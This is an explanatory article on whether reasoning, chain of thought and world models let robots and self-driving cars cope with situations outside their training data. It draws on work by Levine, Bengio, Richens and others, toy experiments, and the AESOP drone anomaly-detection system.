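# Whether reasoning and world models let robots generalise to unusual situations beyond their training data

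## The proposal: notice that something is unusual, slow down and think

A robot's policy is the part of its software that turns what the machine senses into its next actions. A self-driving car counts as a robot, and its policy turns camera images into steering and braking. Engineers once wrote policies largely by hand, but they now train many of them on examples. A trained policy tends to work well in situations that resemble its examples and to fail, sometimes badly, in others. Nobody can record an example of everything that happens on a street or in a kitchen, so roboticists have looked for another way to handle the situations that the examples leave out.

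People seem to handle unusual situations by noticing that something is odd, slowing down, and using reasoning or prediction to choose a sensible action. One proposal is to build robots that do the same, which might let them cope with situations they have never practised.

### What a policy learns from examples

The simplest way to train a policy is imitation. A person drives the car, or steers a robot arm by remote control, while the machine records its sensor readings and the person's actions at each moment. Engineers then adjust a neural network until, given the readings, it outputs something close to the person's action. The recording doesn't include the driver's reason for braking, so the network may rely on anything in the picture that happened to go along with braking.

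*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives a household example of the problem. Pots and pans are usually in kitchens, so a robot arm's vision software may learn to identify them partly by the background and then fail to recognise a pan on a sofa.

A system's training distribution is the range of situations its training data covers and how often each occurs. A case outside that range is out-of-distribution. Sinha and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed precise definition of the term. This is a problem because almost every case is new in some respects and familiar in others. The pan on the sofa, for example, is an ordinary pan in new surroundings. "Out-of-distribution" therefore means little unless someone specifies what is new: the appearance, object, task, rule or physics.

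A case can also fall within the training distribution and still cause trouble because the data contains few examples like it. Engineers call such cases the long tail, meaning the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. If a thousand kinds of unusual situation each occur once in a million miles, a car meets one of them every thousand miles on average. *Patronus* (2026), which describes a driving system built for such cases, gives three examples: a double-parked delivery truck that blocks the only open lane, a pedestrian who steps into the road away from any crossing, and a worker who waves cars through a red light.

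Imitation can also go wrong in scenes that are not very strange. A small steering error puts the car slightly off any line that a recorded driver took. The view from there is a little less like the training data, so the next output is likely to be a little worse. As *Patronus* describes it, the errors compound as the policy drifts into states its data never covered.

### The driver and the fire truck

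Sergey Levine, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, illustrated the proposal with a driving example in *Sergey Levine*, a 2026 interview about humanoid robots in The Peterman Post. A driver comes upon a fire truck and a lot of traffic cones, has never been in that situation before, and knows from common sense to slow down. "Maybe I don't know how to react optimally," as Levine put it, but the driver does not carry on through the cones.

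Levine listed this as a milestone that robots have not yet reached. It would be a concrete and practically useful demonstration that engineers can transfer common sense to a robot and make it more robust. He also gave a more ordinary example from his own company. During a test, a robot told to put away the kitchen utensils could not open the drawer, slid over to the oven next to it, and started putting the utensils in there. On Levine's account, the milestone would include recovering from such a mistake by opening the oven and taking the spatula out again.

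Levine had defined common sense the year before, speaking to Dwarkesh Patel in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), as the ability to make reasonable guesses about what might happen without first having to make the mistake and learn from it. His example was a sign warning of a slippery floor. A vision-language model (VLM) is trained on images and text, and can describe a scene and answer questions about it. If someone asks it what happens to a person who walks across the floor, it will give a sensible answer, which no autonomous car of 2009 could have done. He cautioned, though, that these models "will not give you expert behavior".

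The VLM's guess draws on its training data, which includes a vast amount of text and pictures from the internet, where wet floors and fire engines are common. The proposal is attractive because a scene that the robot's own cameras and motors never recorded may still be familiar to the VLM that interprets it. The phrase "beyond the training data" is therefore ambiguous, since it could refer to the robot's data or the VLM's.

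### Habit and attention

The idea predates the models that now make it look practical. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, built a keynote lecture around it in 2019. According to TechTalks' *System 2 deep learning* (2019), he asked the audience to imagine driving in a familiar neighbourhood, where a driver can rely on habit and chat to a passenger. In an unfamiliar area, the same driver has to concentrate, watch the street signs and use a map. Bengio's slides, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (2019), use the psychological terms System 1 for fast, intuitive, habitual processing and System 2 for slow, sequential, deliberate reasoning. The slides place the deep learning of the time under System 1 and present System 2 as future work.

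In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio (2020) turned the contrast into a hypothesis that learning systems would generalise better out-of-distribution if engineers built in the assumptions that conscious thought relies on. They give the example of a driver heading home from the office who meets a road block and has to ask the passenger to be quiet. People very commonly need conscious attention when a situation departs from routine, and Goyal and Bengio suspect that this ability evolved because life keeps changing in this way.

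In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022), Bengio explains why thinking should help in a situation nobody has practised, using the example of a North American driver who rents a car in London. One traffic law has changed, but the laws of physics are the same and people behave mostly the same way. A driver whose knowledge comes in separate pieces can keep the changed rule in mind, check each impulse against it, and go on using everything else they know. A network that has learned driving as a single mapping from images to steering has no separate traffic rule that can be replaced.

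This claim is primarily about people and extends to machines only by analogy. Stephen Hanson, the brain-imaging researcher who was interviewing Bengio, objected that humans are not very good at this either. Bengio replied that they are better than machines. Goyal and Bengio add that deliberate thought relies on unconscious processing for much of its work, which people tend to forget when they cite the fast-and-slow picture. If the analogy holds, a robot cannot make up for poor reflexes by thinking harder.

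### Where the chain can break

To slow the car after the cones come into view, the system has to detect that the scene is unusual, infer what is going on, choose a suitable action, and carry it out in time.

Unusual situations are hard to notice because a network's confidence is a poor guide to whether its input is unfamiliar. Sinha and colleagues observe that image classifiers are often confidently wrong on out-of-distribution inputs. This is a particular worry for two-speed designs in which a fast controller always runs and a slower reasoning model advises it only when something looks odd.

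A ball rolling into the street is the standard example of inference. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) use it in *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* to show what they think current cars lack. A system should infer from the ball that an unseen child may follow, and brake early. The ball itself is barely a hazard, and detecting balls more accurately would not enable the system to anticipate the child.

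A model can understand a scene without knowing how to act in it. *SteerVLA* (2026) includes a case study in which a construction site blocks a lane. An off-the-shelf VLM could roughly describe the situation but struggled to work out what the car should do at that moment. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

A robot that stops to think may carry out its action too late. Goyal and Bengio estimate that people's habitual responses can take as little as a tenth of a second, while deliberate thought takes seconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second and about 42 metres in three seconds. Language models also take time to respond, and Yu and colleagues call the tension between slow deliberation and the millisecond demands of vehicle control fundamental and unresolved. The action may also contradict the reasoning, as when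 a model writes that the car should yield and then outputs a path that does not. This is the problem named in the title of *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026).

It matters whether a test is open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop test compares a system's planned actions with a recording, so a late or slightly wrong action doesn't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test it does, so a car that brakes late reaches the cones before it stops.

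Suppose that each of the four links works 90% of the time and that they fail independently of one another. Then the whole chain works with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.6561,

or about 66%. Roughly one unusual case in three goes wrong, although every component looks respectable by itself. To reach 90% overall, each link would have to work about 97.4% of the time.

The four links probably don't fail independently. If the same few scenes break all four, the chain could succeed as often as 90% of the time. If every failure falls on a different scene, it succeeds only 60% of the time. The fast policy might also slow down for the cones without the system detecting that they were odd. So 66% is not a forecast for any actual robot, but the arithmetic is a reason for caution when evidence on a single link, such as a high score for describing strange scenes, is used to support claims about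 what the car does.

### Four ways for a situation to be new

Which link gives way depends a good deal on what is new about the case.

Sometimes only the appearance of a situation has changed. Sinha and colleagues imagine a delivery drone flying at night with a vision model that learned from daytime images. The obstacles and the right manoeuvres are the same, so the weak point is perception. A reasoning model that relies on the same faulty perception may reach a wrong conclusion even if its reasoning is sound.

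People can understand a new combination of familiar things from its parts. Bengio's slides give the example of escaping from a car by breaking the window with a headrest. This combination might have zero probability in a training distribution, in which case no amount of data from that distribution would contain it. Linguists and machine-learning researchers call the ability to understand such combinations systematic generalisation.

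Robots show early signs of generalising to tasks outside their training data. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot's attempt to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, which the company calls zero-shot, meaning without any training example of that task. After a few false starts, the robot did part of the job but did not finish. It did much better with step-by-step spoken coaching. The company then searched its data and found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, along with related data from a public collection. This makes it unclear how new the task was, and novelty will remain hard to judge as datasets grow. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports the company's concession that, with a dataset so large and varied, it can hardly determine which tasks are truly novel.

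A third kind of novelty is a change in a rule or in what something means socially, such as having to drive on the left. The worker waving cars through a red light is a subtler example, because the worker, the light and the junction may all be familiar, and the only change is which signal drivers must obey. Reasoning in words looks most promising for this kind of novelty, since a person can state the change in a sentence.

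The proposal is least promising for new physics. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) gives the example of a tennis ball that bounces higher than any ball encountered before. A change in an object's mass, friction or elasticity can be invisible until something touches the object, so a camera-based alarm would have nothing to detect beforehand. The robot would then have no reason to slow down and think until, for example, a cup was already slipping from its grip.

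Other researchers classify unusual situations differently. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) sorts them by whether the initial image, the instruction or the required behaviour has changed, which suits controlled tests on robot arms. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) sorts by what in the world is new, from single objects and agents up to relations and general rules. It also points out that something is novel only in comparison with a model or past experience. If an AI system's model puts the maximum range of missiles at 50 kilometres and one flies 51, someone has to decide whether that difference is large enough to count as novel. A robot that stops for every difference that small will get little done. Real cases also mix different kinds of novelty. Physical Intelligence notes that a household robot needs to know how to grip a spoon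 it has not seen before, perhaps in a pile of dirty dishes, and also where people keep their shoes.

### Slowing down and coping

Levine's driver does something safe, which Levine says may not be the best response. A safe response avoids harm, while a competent one also completes the task, as when the car finds its way round the fire truck or the robot finds the right drawer.

The safe response is much easier to engineer. A fallback manoeuvre is a preset action, such as stopping or pulling over, that the system takes when it is unsure. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) describes switching to a fail-safe mode or handing control to a human operator as the usual options once a robot has identified an unfamiliar input. Neither requires the robot to understand the situation. In the toy calculation above, the robot only has to notice the problem and stop in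 time, so it succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, compared with 66% for the full chain. A good safety record in unusual situations is therefore weak evidence that a robot reasoned about them.

Stopping has limits, however. A car that halts in the lane the fire crew needs avoids a collision but blocks the crew, and a drone with a failing motor cannot pause in mid-air. Even choosing a safe response sometimes requires understanding the situation, and in these cases the proposal requires more than detecting something unusual and stopping.

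### Two routes, and the case for more experience

Engineers are pursuing two main ways of supplying the thinking. One is written reasoning, also called chain of thought, in which a model describes the scene, its causes and a plan in text before acting. It usually comes as part of a vision-language-action model (VLA), a vision-language model trained further to output robot or vehicle actions. NVIDIA (2026) announced its Alpamayo models for self-driving cars that January, saying that such systems can work through novel or rare scenarios step by step. Alpamayo 1 takes in video and outputs a path for the car and a written trace of the reasoning. It is a large model, with 10 billion parameters, and NVIDIA intends developers to use it as a teacher for smaller models that run in the car instead. Yu and colleagues want to go further and make reasoning the "cognitive core" of the whole driving system.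 They argue that perception is no longer the main bottleneck, though they do not claim that it is solved.

The other route is a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen next, often given a candidate action. A robot can use one to compare the likely results of several actions, or to generate an image of the next stage of a task and then work out the movements that lead there. A world action model (WAM) predicts actions together with future video, or a compressed form of that video.

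Levine thinks the choice between words and pictures depends on the problem. He told The Peterman Post that words are good for transferring the structure of a task, such as opening the drawer before putting the silverware in, but that he prefers images for movement. A rock climber, he said, probably pictures a reach rather than describing it in centimetres. His colleagues got an industrial arm to fold a T-shirt, without any shirt-folding data for that arm, by having the system first generate an image of the next milestone. But folding a shirt with an unfamiliar arm is quite different from recovering after a surprise, and Physical Intelligence still describes having its model "think through" unseen tasks and revise the plan afterwards as future work.

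An opposing view is that only wider experience can prepare a system for rare cases. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) quotes Elon Musk as saying in January 2026, in the discussion that followed NVIDIA's announcement, that safe unsupervised driving needs "roughly 10 billion miles of training data" because reality has "a super long tail of complexity". Tesla's fleet had driven that far by May, but Carscoops' *Musk Said 10 Billion Miles Would Crack 'Safe Unsupervised' FSD* reported that an unsupervised version of the company's Full Self-Driving software still did not appear close. This is stronger evidence against Musk's figure than against the need for wider experience, because not all miles driven are used for training, and ten billion motorway miles may include fewer encounters with fire trucks than one million miles in a city centre.

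For robot arms, the argument from experience is about reflexes. Generalist AI's *Physical Commonsense* describes people nudging a tightly packed book sideways to make room for their fingers, or briefly setting down something heavy that has begun to slip. The company holds that this sort of common sense is reflex, built up through a lifetime of handling things. If it is right, much of what looks like good judgement in a kitchen happens too fast to be thought through first, in words or in pictures.

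Levine partly agrees with both camps. He credits Waymo's progress to its decision to put its cars into the messy conditions of San Francisco, and *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (Heater, 2026) presents him as arguing that the next phase of robotics depends on collecting the right real-world data and learning from it efficiently. In his view, robots need common sense for the situations they don't get to practise and can learn to handle the rest through practice. The two contributions are hard to separate because a model that reasons has usually also had more training, and on different data, than the model it outperforms. The clearest way to separate them is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and keeps the rest. Here, it would compare the same robot, trained on the same data, with and without reasoning.

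## What theory and small synthetic experiments show

An ablation can show that reasoning helped one robot on one set of tests. Without some further assumption, success on familiar streets cannot show whether reasoning will also help on an unfamiliar one.

Suppose a car's training data contains thousands of junctions with working traffic lights and no road workers. The rules "stop at red" and "stop at red unless a worker waves you through" both fit every recording, and they would score the same on new tests from junctions like these. They differ only when a worker waves the car through a red light, and nothing in the recordings shows which is right. Which rule the car learns depends on the design of the network, its earlier training, or a preference that an engineer built in. Researchers call these influences the learner's inductive bias.

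The general version is the no-free-lunch theorem. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a loose form of it, in which no learning algorithm can beat another on average if any rule could have generated the data. A robot that does well in new situations therefore does so partly because its learning algorithm makes assumptions that happen to suit the world.

### A bound on error in a new setting

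Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked what one would have to assume to get a guarantee. They consider a yes-or-no classifier that learns in a source domain, where labelled examples are plentiful, and then works in a target domain, where there are few or none. One of their examples is a spam filter that learned from one group of users and now has to sort a new user's mail. Leaving aside a term for limited samples, they prove that

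target error ≤ source error + ½ × distance + shared error.

Source error is how often the classifier is wrong where it learned.

Any two rules that the learner could have ended up with disagree at some rate in each domain. Half the distance between the domains is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair of rules. The two junction rules never disagree in the training data. If workers wave cars through 5% of the red lights in a new city, the rules disagree at 5% of red lights there, so half the distance is at least 5 percentage points. A change that no candidate rule responds to, such as fresh paint on the kerb, does not increase the distance. Engineers can estimate the distance without labels by training another classifier to tell source examples from target examples. The harder the examples are to tell apart, the smaller the distance.

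Shared error is the lowest sum of errors that a single rule can achieve across the two domains. It is large when the same input requires different answers in each domain. For example, if a car's sensors cannot reveal whether it is in France or Britain, no single rule about which side of the road to drive on works in both countries, and better training in France will not help.

If the source error is 2%, half the distance between the source and target domains is 10 percentage points, and the shared error is 3%, the classifier's error in the target domain is at most 15%.

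In the target domain, the classifier can be wrong only where the best shared rule is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement there is at most their disagreement in the source domain plus half the distance between the domains. In the source domain, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The classifier's target error is therefore at most its source error plus half the distance plus the shared error, which is the sum of the best shared rule's errors in the two domains.

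The bound is of limited use to a robot at a fire scene. Estimating the distance requires a sample from the new domain, and the robot has only the scene in front of it. A flexible network can also represent so many rules that some pair of them will disagree almost anywhere, which increases the distance until the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Because the bound is an upper limit on error, a large value doesn't mean the classifier will fail.

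Still, it gives a way to state what reasoning might contribute. An image of a road closure at dusk may look unlike anything in the training data, while the description "a worker is directing traffic around an obstruction" may match many earlier cases. Working from the description could shrink the distance between the new situation and the training data. But if the description leaves out something that matters, such as which way the worker is pointing, no rule that relies on the description can be right in both, and the shared error goes up.

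### What a competent agent must have learned

Researchers at Google DeepMind assumed that an agent copes with change and worked out what it must have learned, which the error bound does not show.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that observes part of a situation, makes one decision and receives a score. A causal model of the situation specifies which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities. An intervention on one or more variables then shifts the environment. The agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain. Its regret is how far its average score falls below the best possible.

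"Robust agents learn causal world models" proves that if an agent makes the best decision under every shift in a certain broad family, the causal model of everything that affects its score can be reconstructed from its decisions. This holds for almost all environments, except finely tuned ones where some variable makes no difference to the average score. If the agent falls slightly short of the best average score (a small regret), the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the regret.

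One example is a doctor who moves to a new ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor has to judge which patients are at high risk without experimenting on them. To do this well under many such changes, the doctor must know how treatments affect diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

The proof relies on the points at which the best decision changes. For example, across a series of wards in which a growing share of patients has had the treatment, the best decision for a patient with given symptoms changes at some share from "high risk" to "low risk". At that share, the two decisions are equally good on average, which gives an equation relating the probabilities in the causal model. Enough of these equations, from enough different shifts, determine all the probabilities.

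The theorem covers only decisions that do not alter the situation before they are scored. This can include diagnosis but excludes driving, where braking changes what happens next. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to tasks like driving, because the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deal with agents that do act on their surroundings. They assume a world with a finite number of states, all of them visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and with probabilities that never change. The agent can pursue goals made up of several sub-goals in order. For every goal with up to n sub-goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The agent's choices then determine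 an estimate of P whose error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

An experimenter can extract the estimate by offering the agent a choice between two bets on an action that it will repeat, say, 100 times. One bet wins if the action has a certain result at most k times, and the other wins if it has that result more than k times. If the agent switches bets when k is about 30, its choices imply that the result has a probability of about 30%. An agent that cares only about the next step never has to make such bets, and Richens and colleagues prove that its choices need not contain any information about these probabilities.

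The formula's error limit is looser for rare events, relative to their probability. If an agent does at least 90% as well as possible on goals made up of 101 sub-goals, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points for a transition that happens half the time. For one that happens once in a thousand times, the limit is 0.47 points, nearly five times the transition's own probability, so the agent could satisfy the theorem while acting as if the transition never happened. Bringing the limit below that probability would require goals with more than 2,200 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent need not learn some low-probability transitions, which are the kind that make up the long tail.

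Richens and Everitt also prove a version of the converse of these theorems. An agent has what it needs to find good decisions if it has an accurate causal model of all the relevant variables and knows what has changed. This doesn't guarantee that a robot with a world model will cope with change, because the robot learns its model from particular data, and accuracy on that data doesn't imply accuracy elsewhere. Suppose the recordings show wipers moving whenever the road is wet. They are consistent both with rain making drivers switch on the wipers and with wipers making the road wet. A model that has learned the second explanation predicts every recording correctly, but it also predicts a slippery road when a driver uses the wipers to clear dust.

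Richens and colleagues also show that adapting to an altered environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one. A household robot might therefore take on many new tasks in a kitchen it models well and still fail when the floor is wet.

Later work removes some of the assumptions but not this gap. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only good average performance and covers agents that act partly at random or see only part of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theory in the same direction. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must represent a distinction its goals never test. If wet and dry floors never called for different behaviour in training, a robot's competence in training is no evidence that it can tell them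 apart.

### Small errors over many steps

A robot that plans with a world model predicts the next moment, then feeds that prediction back in to get the moment after it. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and one wrong step spoils everything after it, then the whole prediction is right with probability p to the power of the number of steps. Over 50 steps,

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61 and 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08.

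A model that is 99% accurate at each step has a 61% chance of a correct prediction after 50 steps, and one that is 95% accurate has a chance of about 8%. At ten steps per second, 50 steps cover five seconds. To be right 90% of the time after 50 steps, a model would need about 99.8% accuracy at each one.

The same arithmetic applies to written reasoning, where each sentence builds on the last. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) prove, without assuming independence, that the error of a final answer is at most the sum of the errors of the individual steps, times a factor that doesn't depend on the number of steps. They also construct a task in which the error grows in proportion to the number of steps, so accuracy at each step can't by itself guarantee that the error won't grow this way.

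Training can slow the growth of errors, however. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained a network to predict planetary orbits and then had it continue an orbit for 50 steps from its own outputs. Small early errors built up quickly and often sent the predicted planet into the sun or off to infinity. Adding a moderate amount of random noise to the positions in the training data taught the network to cope with slightly wrong inputs, and its orbits stayed much closer to the true ones. Too much noise made the predictions worse again.

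A robot can also predict a few steps, act, and then predict again from a fresh camera image, so that its old prediction errors no longer feed into the next prediction. Errors still compound within each prediction, which limits how far ahead the robot can usefully plan. This limit matters most for actions it cannot undo.

### Written reasoning on invented puzzles

Nobody knows everything a large language model was trained on, so it's hard to say whether a given problem is new to it. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on invented puzzles. The puzzles use two operations on short strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. The models learned to apply two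 operations in a row and to write out the intermediate string before the answer.

The models got the whole chain right 100% of the time on combinations of operations that had appeared in training, 0.01% of the time on new combinations of familiar operations, and never when an operation was unfamiliar. In one test, the models had trained on three of the four possible pairs of operations and were then given the fourth, moving the first letter to the end twice. They wrote the correct reasoning every time but gave the correct answer only 0.01% of the time. In another test, they wrote the wrong steps every time but always got the right answer, because the order of the two operations does not affect the result.

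Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters until the string had four. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this kind of reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

The word "mirage" may be too strong, even for these models. Exact-match scoring counts an answer with one wrong letter as a complete failure, and the models' outputs on the new combinations were on average fairly close to correct. The models also learned a new combination quickly once about 15 in every 100,000 training examples covered it. This helps when someone can collect such examples beforehand, but not when a robot has to get the case right the first time.

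Such narrow training may also teach a model little about combining operations in general. Two operations make only four ordered pairs, and a model that practises three of them can do well by memorising each one. Liang and colleagues used five operations on strings of symbols, such as reversing a string or removing duplicates. They started from Qwen3-4B, a language model already trained on ordinary text, then trained it on short chains of operations and tested it on longer ones, with and without written steps.

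| Training examples | Written steps | 3 operations | 5 operations | 7 operations | 9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation each | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| One operation each | No | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Three operations each | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three operations each | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

With the same base model and puzzles, writing out the steps made a very large difference. This is close to the ablation one would like to see on robots. In a further test, the researchers removed one operation from all the multi-step training examples, so the model had practised that operation only in isolation. With written steps, the model still solved 87% of nine-operation chains when the missing operation was reversal and 67% when it was duplication. Without written steps, it solved 5.5% and 3.4% respectively.

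The table also shows that assuming a constant error rate can be too optimistic. A model that gets 91.8% of three-step chains right is about 97% accurate per step. At that rate it should get 77% of nine-step chains right, but the model trained on single operations got 22%. Its error rate per step was higher on longer chains.

Part of the benefit came from restating the current string and the remaining operations at each written step. When Liang and colleagues removed these restatements, accuracy fell from 85% to 68% on seven-step chains but barely fell on three-step chains. A robot that writes a plan but doesn't update it as things change might lose some of the same benefit.

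The two sets of results differ in too many ways to say exactly why one model could combine steps and the other could not. Earlier training on text cannot fully explain the difference, because Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they fine-tuned two larger language models, of 8 and 14 billion parameters. *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, a 2025 paper, found that training on written steps led models to generalise on another set of synthetic tasks, though it looked only at new cases within the same task. It also warns against treating the written steps as the computation the model performs.

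Liang and colleagues' theorem identifies an important condition, that each step must be familiar. If the steps differ from the training data, the error limit gains an extra term for every step. Finding the drawer stuck, looking for another one and opening it may be a new sequence of familiar steps. But handling an object with an unfamiliar weight is a new step, even if the robot writes it down first.

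### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A similar test for world models is whether a model that predicts well has learned what produces the events or has found a shortcut that works on the training data. Vafa and colleagues chose planetary motion for this test because the correct explanation is known. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits from the geometry of ellipses, but Isaac Newton explained them with a law of force that also applied to problems unrelated to planets.

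The researchers trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. It did this almost perfectly on solar systems it had never encountered, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network on the same kind of orbits to output the gravitational force on a planet, and used software to search for a formula that matched its outputs. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the search produced the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times one of the masses, which doesn't include distance. It produced a different wrong formula for each of four other samples. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions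 and velocities recovered Newton's law from every sample, so the task was feasible.

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. Networks trained on records of games nearly always chose legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong, but in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. It had kept as much of the board as its training task required. Richens and Everitt cite an earlier Othello experiment that points the other way. Researchers altered a network's internal record of the board, and its moves changed to match, even for boards outside the training distribution. The two findings are compatible, since a network may contain a usable record of the board and still not use it when learning something new.

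Liu and colleagues replied to the orbit result in February 2026. They traced part of the failure to how the original network represented positions. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated neighbouring bins as unrelated symbols, so it had to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and it learned this poorly. Liu and colleagues represented positions as ordinary numbers instead and added noise in training. They also varied how many past positions the network could use.

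When the network received 100 past positions, its internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, and the force less well, at about 0.9. When it received only two, it encoded the force better than the shape, with an R² of 0.999 for the force. So a fairly simple design choice, the number of past positions provided, can determine whether a general-purpose network mainly encodes the shape of the ellipse, as in Kepler's account, or the force, as in Newton's.

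This is a good answer to the claim that such networks cannot represent forces, but a weaker one to the worry about robots. The researchers knew that two positions were enough because they already knew Newton's law, and nobody has a comparable law for a cluttered kitchen. The Kepler network also predicted better over long stretches, so an engineer who chose models by prediction error would have picked the one without the forces. Liu and colleagues only speculate that the Newton network would do better far outside the training data. They showed that one can read the force from the network's activity, whereas Vafa and colleagues had tested whether a network used it for a new task.

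### Video models and simple physics

The world models that roboticists hope to use often predict video. Many are diffusion models, which generate a clip by removing random noise in stages. In work first released in 2024, Kang and colleagues tested whether such models learn basic mechanics. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), summarising their results and those of a later study, reports that making the models larger did not enable them to extrapolate beyond the training distribution, and that their videos instead imitated the nearest training example. This kind of failure could mislead a robot, because a video of an ordinary bounce looks convincing even when the real ball would bounce differently.

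Video models have improved a great deal since then, but the problem remains. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) found in September that even the best ones frequently produce clips that break physical laws. *World Models* (2026), a survey, explains that these models capture regularities, such as that objects generally fall, without enforcing the laws behind them, though in most scenes the difference isn't visible.

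*The Invisible Hand of Physics* reports that researchers can tell from a video model's internal activity whether a scene is physically plausible, even when the video it generates is not. If so, a robot might use that signal to reject bad predictions. But this result has the same weakness as the orbit experiment, since information that researchers can extract from a network does not necessarily shape its output.

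### From toy models to large ones

The models in most of these experiments began with no knowledge, whereas a vision-language model may already know the parts of a scene that is new to the robot. Testing a network trained on three pairs of letter operations cannot measure how much that knowledge helps. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles may miss the richness and ambiguity of natural language, and that they did not test reasoning that combines text with images, which a robot would need.

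Developers of reasoning models now often train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching good answers, and may let them search through several lines of thought. Liang and colleagues' theory also leaves out both of these methods. A model that has learned to check its work might catch an error that would otherwise spoil the remaining steps.

Zhao and colleagues found much the same pattern in models from 62,000 to 14 billion parameters, and the video models that break physical laws are large and were trained on huge amounts of footage, so these results don't show that size solves the problem. The toy experiments show that a model can reason fluently or predict accurately without having learned the general rule that would seem to explain its success. How often this happens in large models has to be measured.

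Generalisation in large models is also hard to measure. With invented puzzles and simulated orbits, researchers can list everything in the training data and say exactly what is new to the model. They usually can't do this with a large model, because developers rarely disclose the training data. Even a developer with full access may struggle, as Physical Intelligence did when it tried to work out how new the air fryer was to its robot.

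## Tests of noticing the unusual and switching to slower thinking

Researchers often cannot tell what is new to a large model, but a robot can record its own ordinary operation and compare each new scene with that record. Researchers can use this comparison to test whether the robot notices unusual scenes. They can also measure how long the slower thinking takes and work out whether the robot has time to wait for it.

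### An alarm, a slower model and a way to buy time

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called AESOP that follows the proposal almost exactly. One of the test robots was a small drone that had to land on a red box.

The researchers first flew the drone over an ordinary clutter of objects and recorded its camera view. An object detector turned each image into phrases naming the objects and saying whether they lay on the ground or on the red box. A small language model then converted the phrases into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings. The stored embeddings are the drone's record of normal conditions.

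In flight, AESOP embeds each new scene and compares the embedding with the closest ones on record. If the match is poor enough, it raises an alarm. In their main tests of the alarm, the researchers set the threshold so that 95% of the recorded scenes would pass when compared with the rest, which meant accepting a false alarm on about 5% of ordinary scenes.

The alarm sends the scene description to a larger language model, which either has the drone continue or selects a fallback manoeuvre, here landing on a blue box or hovering in a holding zone. The model takes seconds to answer. Meanwhile, a motion planner computes a path to every available fallback and makes all the paths share the same first stretch, which is long enough to cover the longest expected delay. The drone flies along this stretch so that it can still reach any fallback once the model answers. It usually has to slow down, because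 a fast drone would soon overshoot one of the landing places.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone then reaches the chosen fallback within a fixed time of the alarm. They assume that the language model answers before the shared stretch ends and that the planner predicts the drone's motion correctly. The proof doesn't cover whether the language model chooses a good fallback.

In 500 simulated flights, AESOP always reached the fallback that the language model had chosen. A planner that kept fallbacks available but ignored the language model's delay did so 23% of the time, and one that looked for a fallback only after identifying the danger did so 15% of the time. This is strong evidence that planning for the delay matters, but a flight counted as a success even if the language model chose a poor fallback.

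On the real drone, a keyboard that was not in the record set off the alarm, and the language model correctly directed the drone to land anyway. The drone diverted to the blue box when another drone was sitting on the red one. There were too few of these demonstrations to give a success rate.

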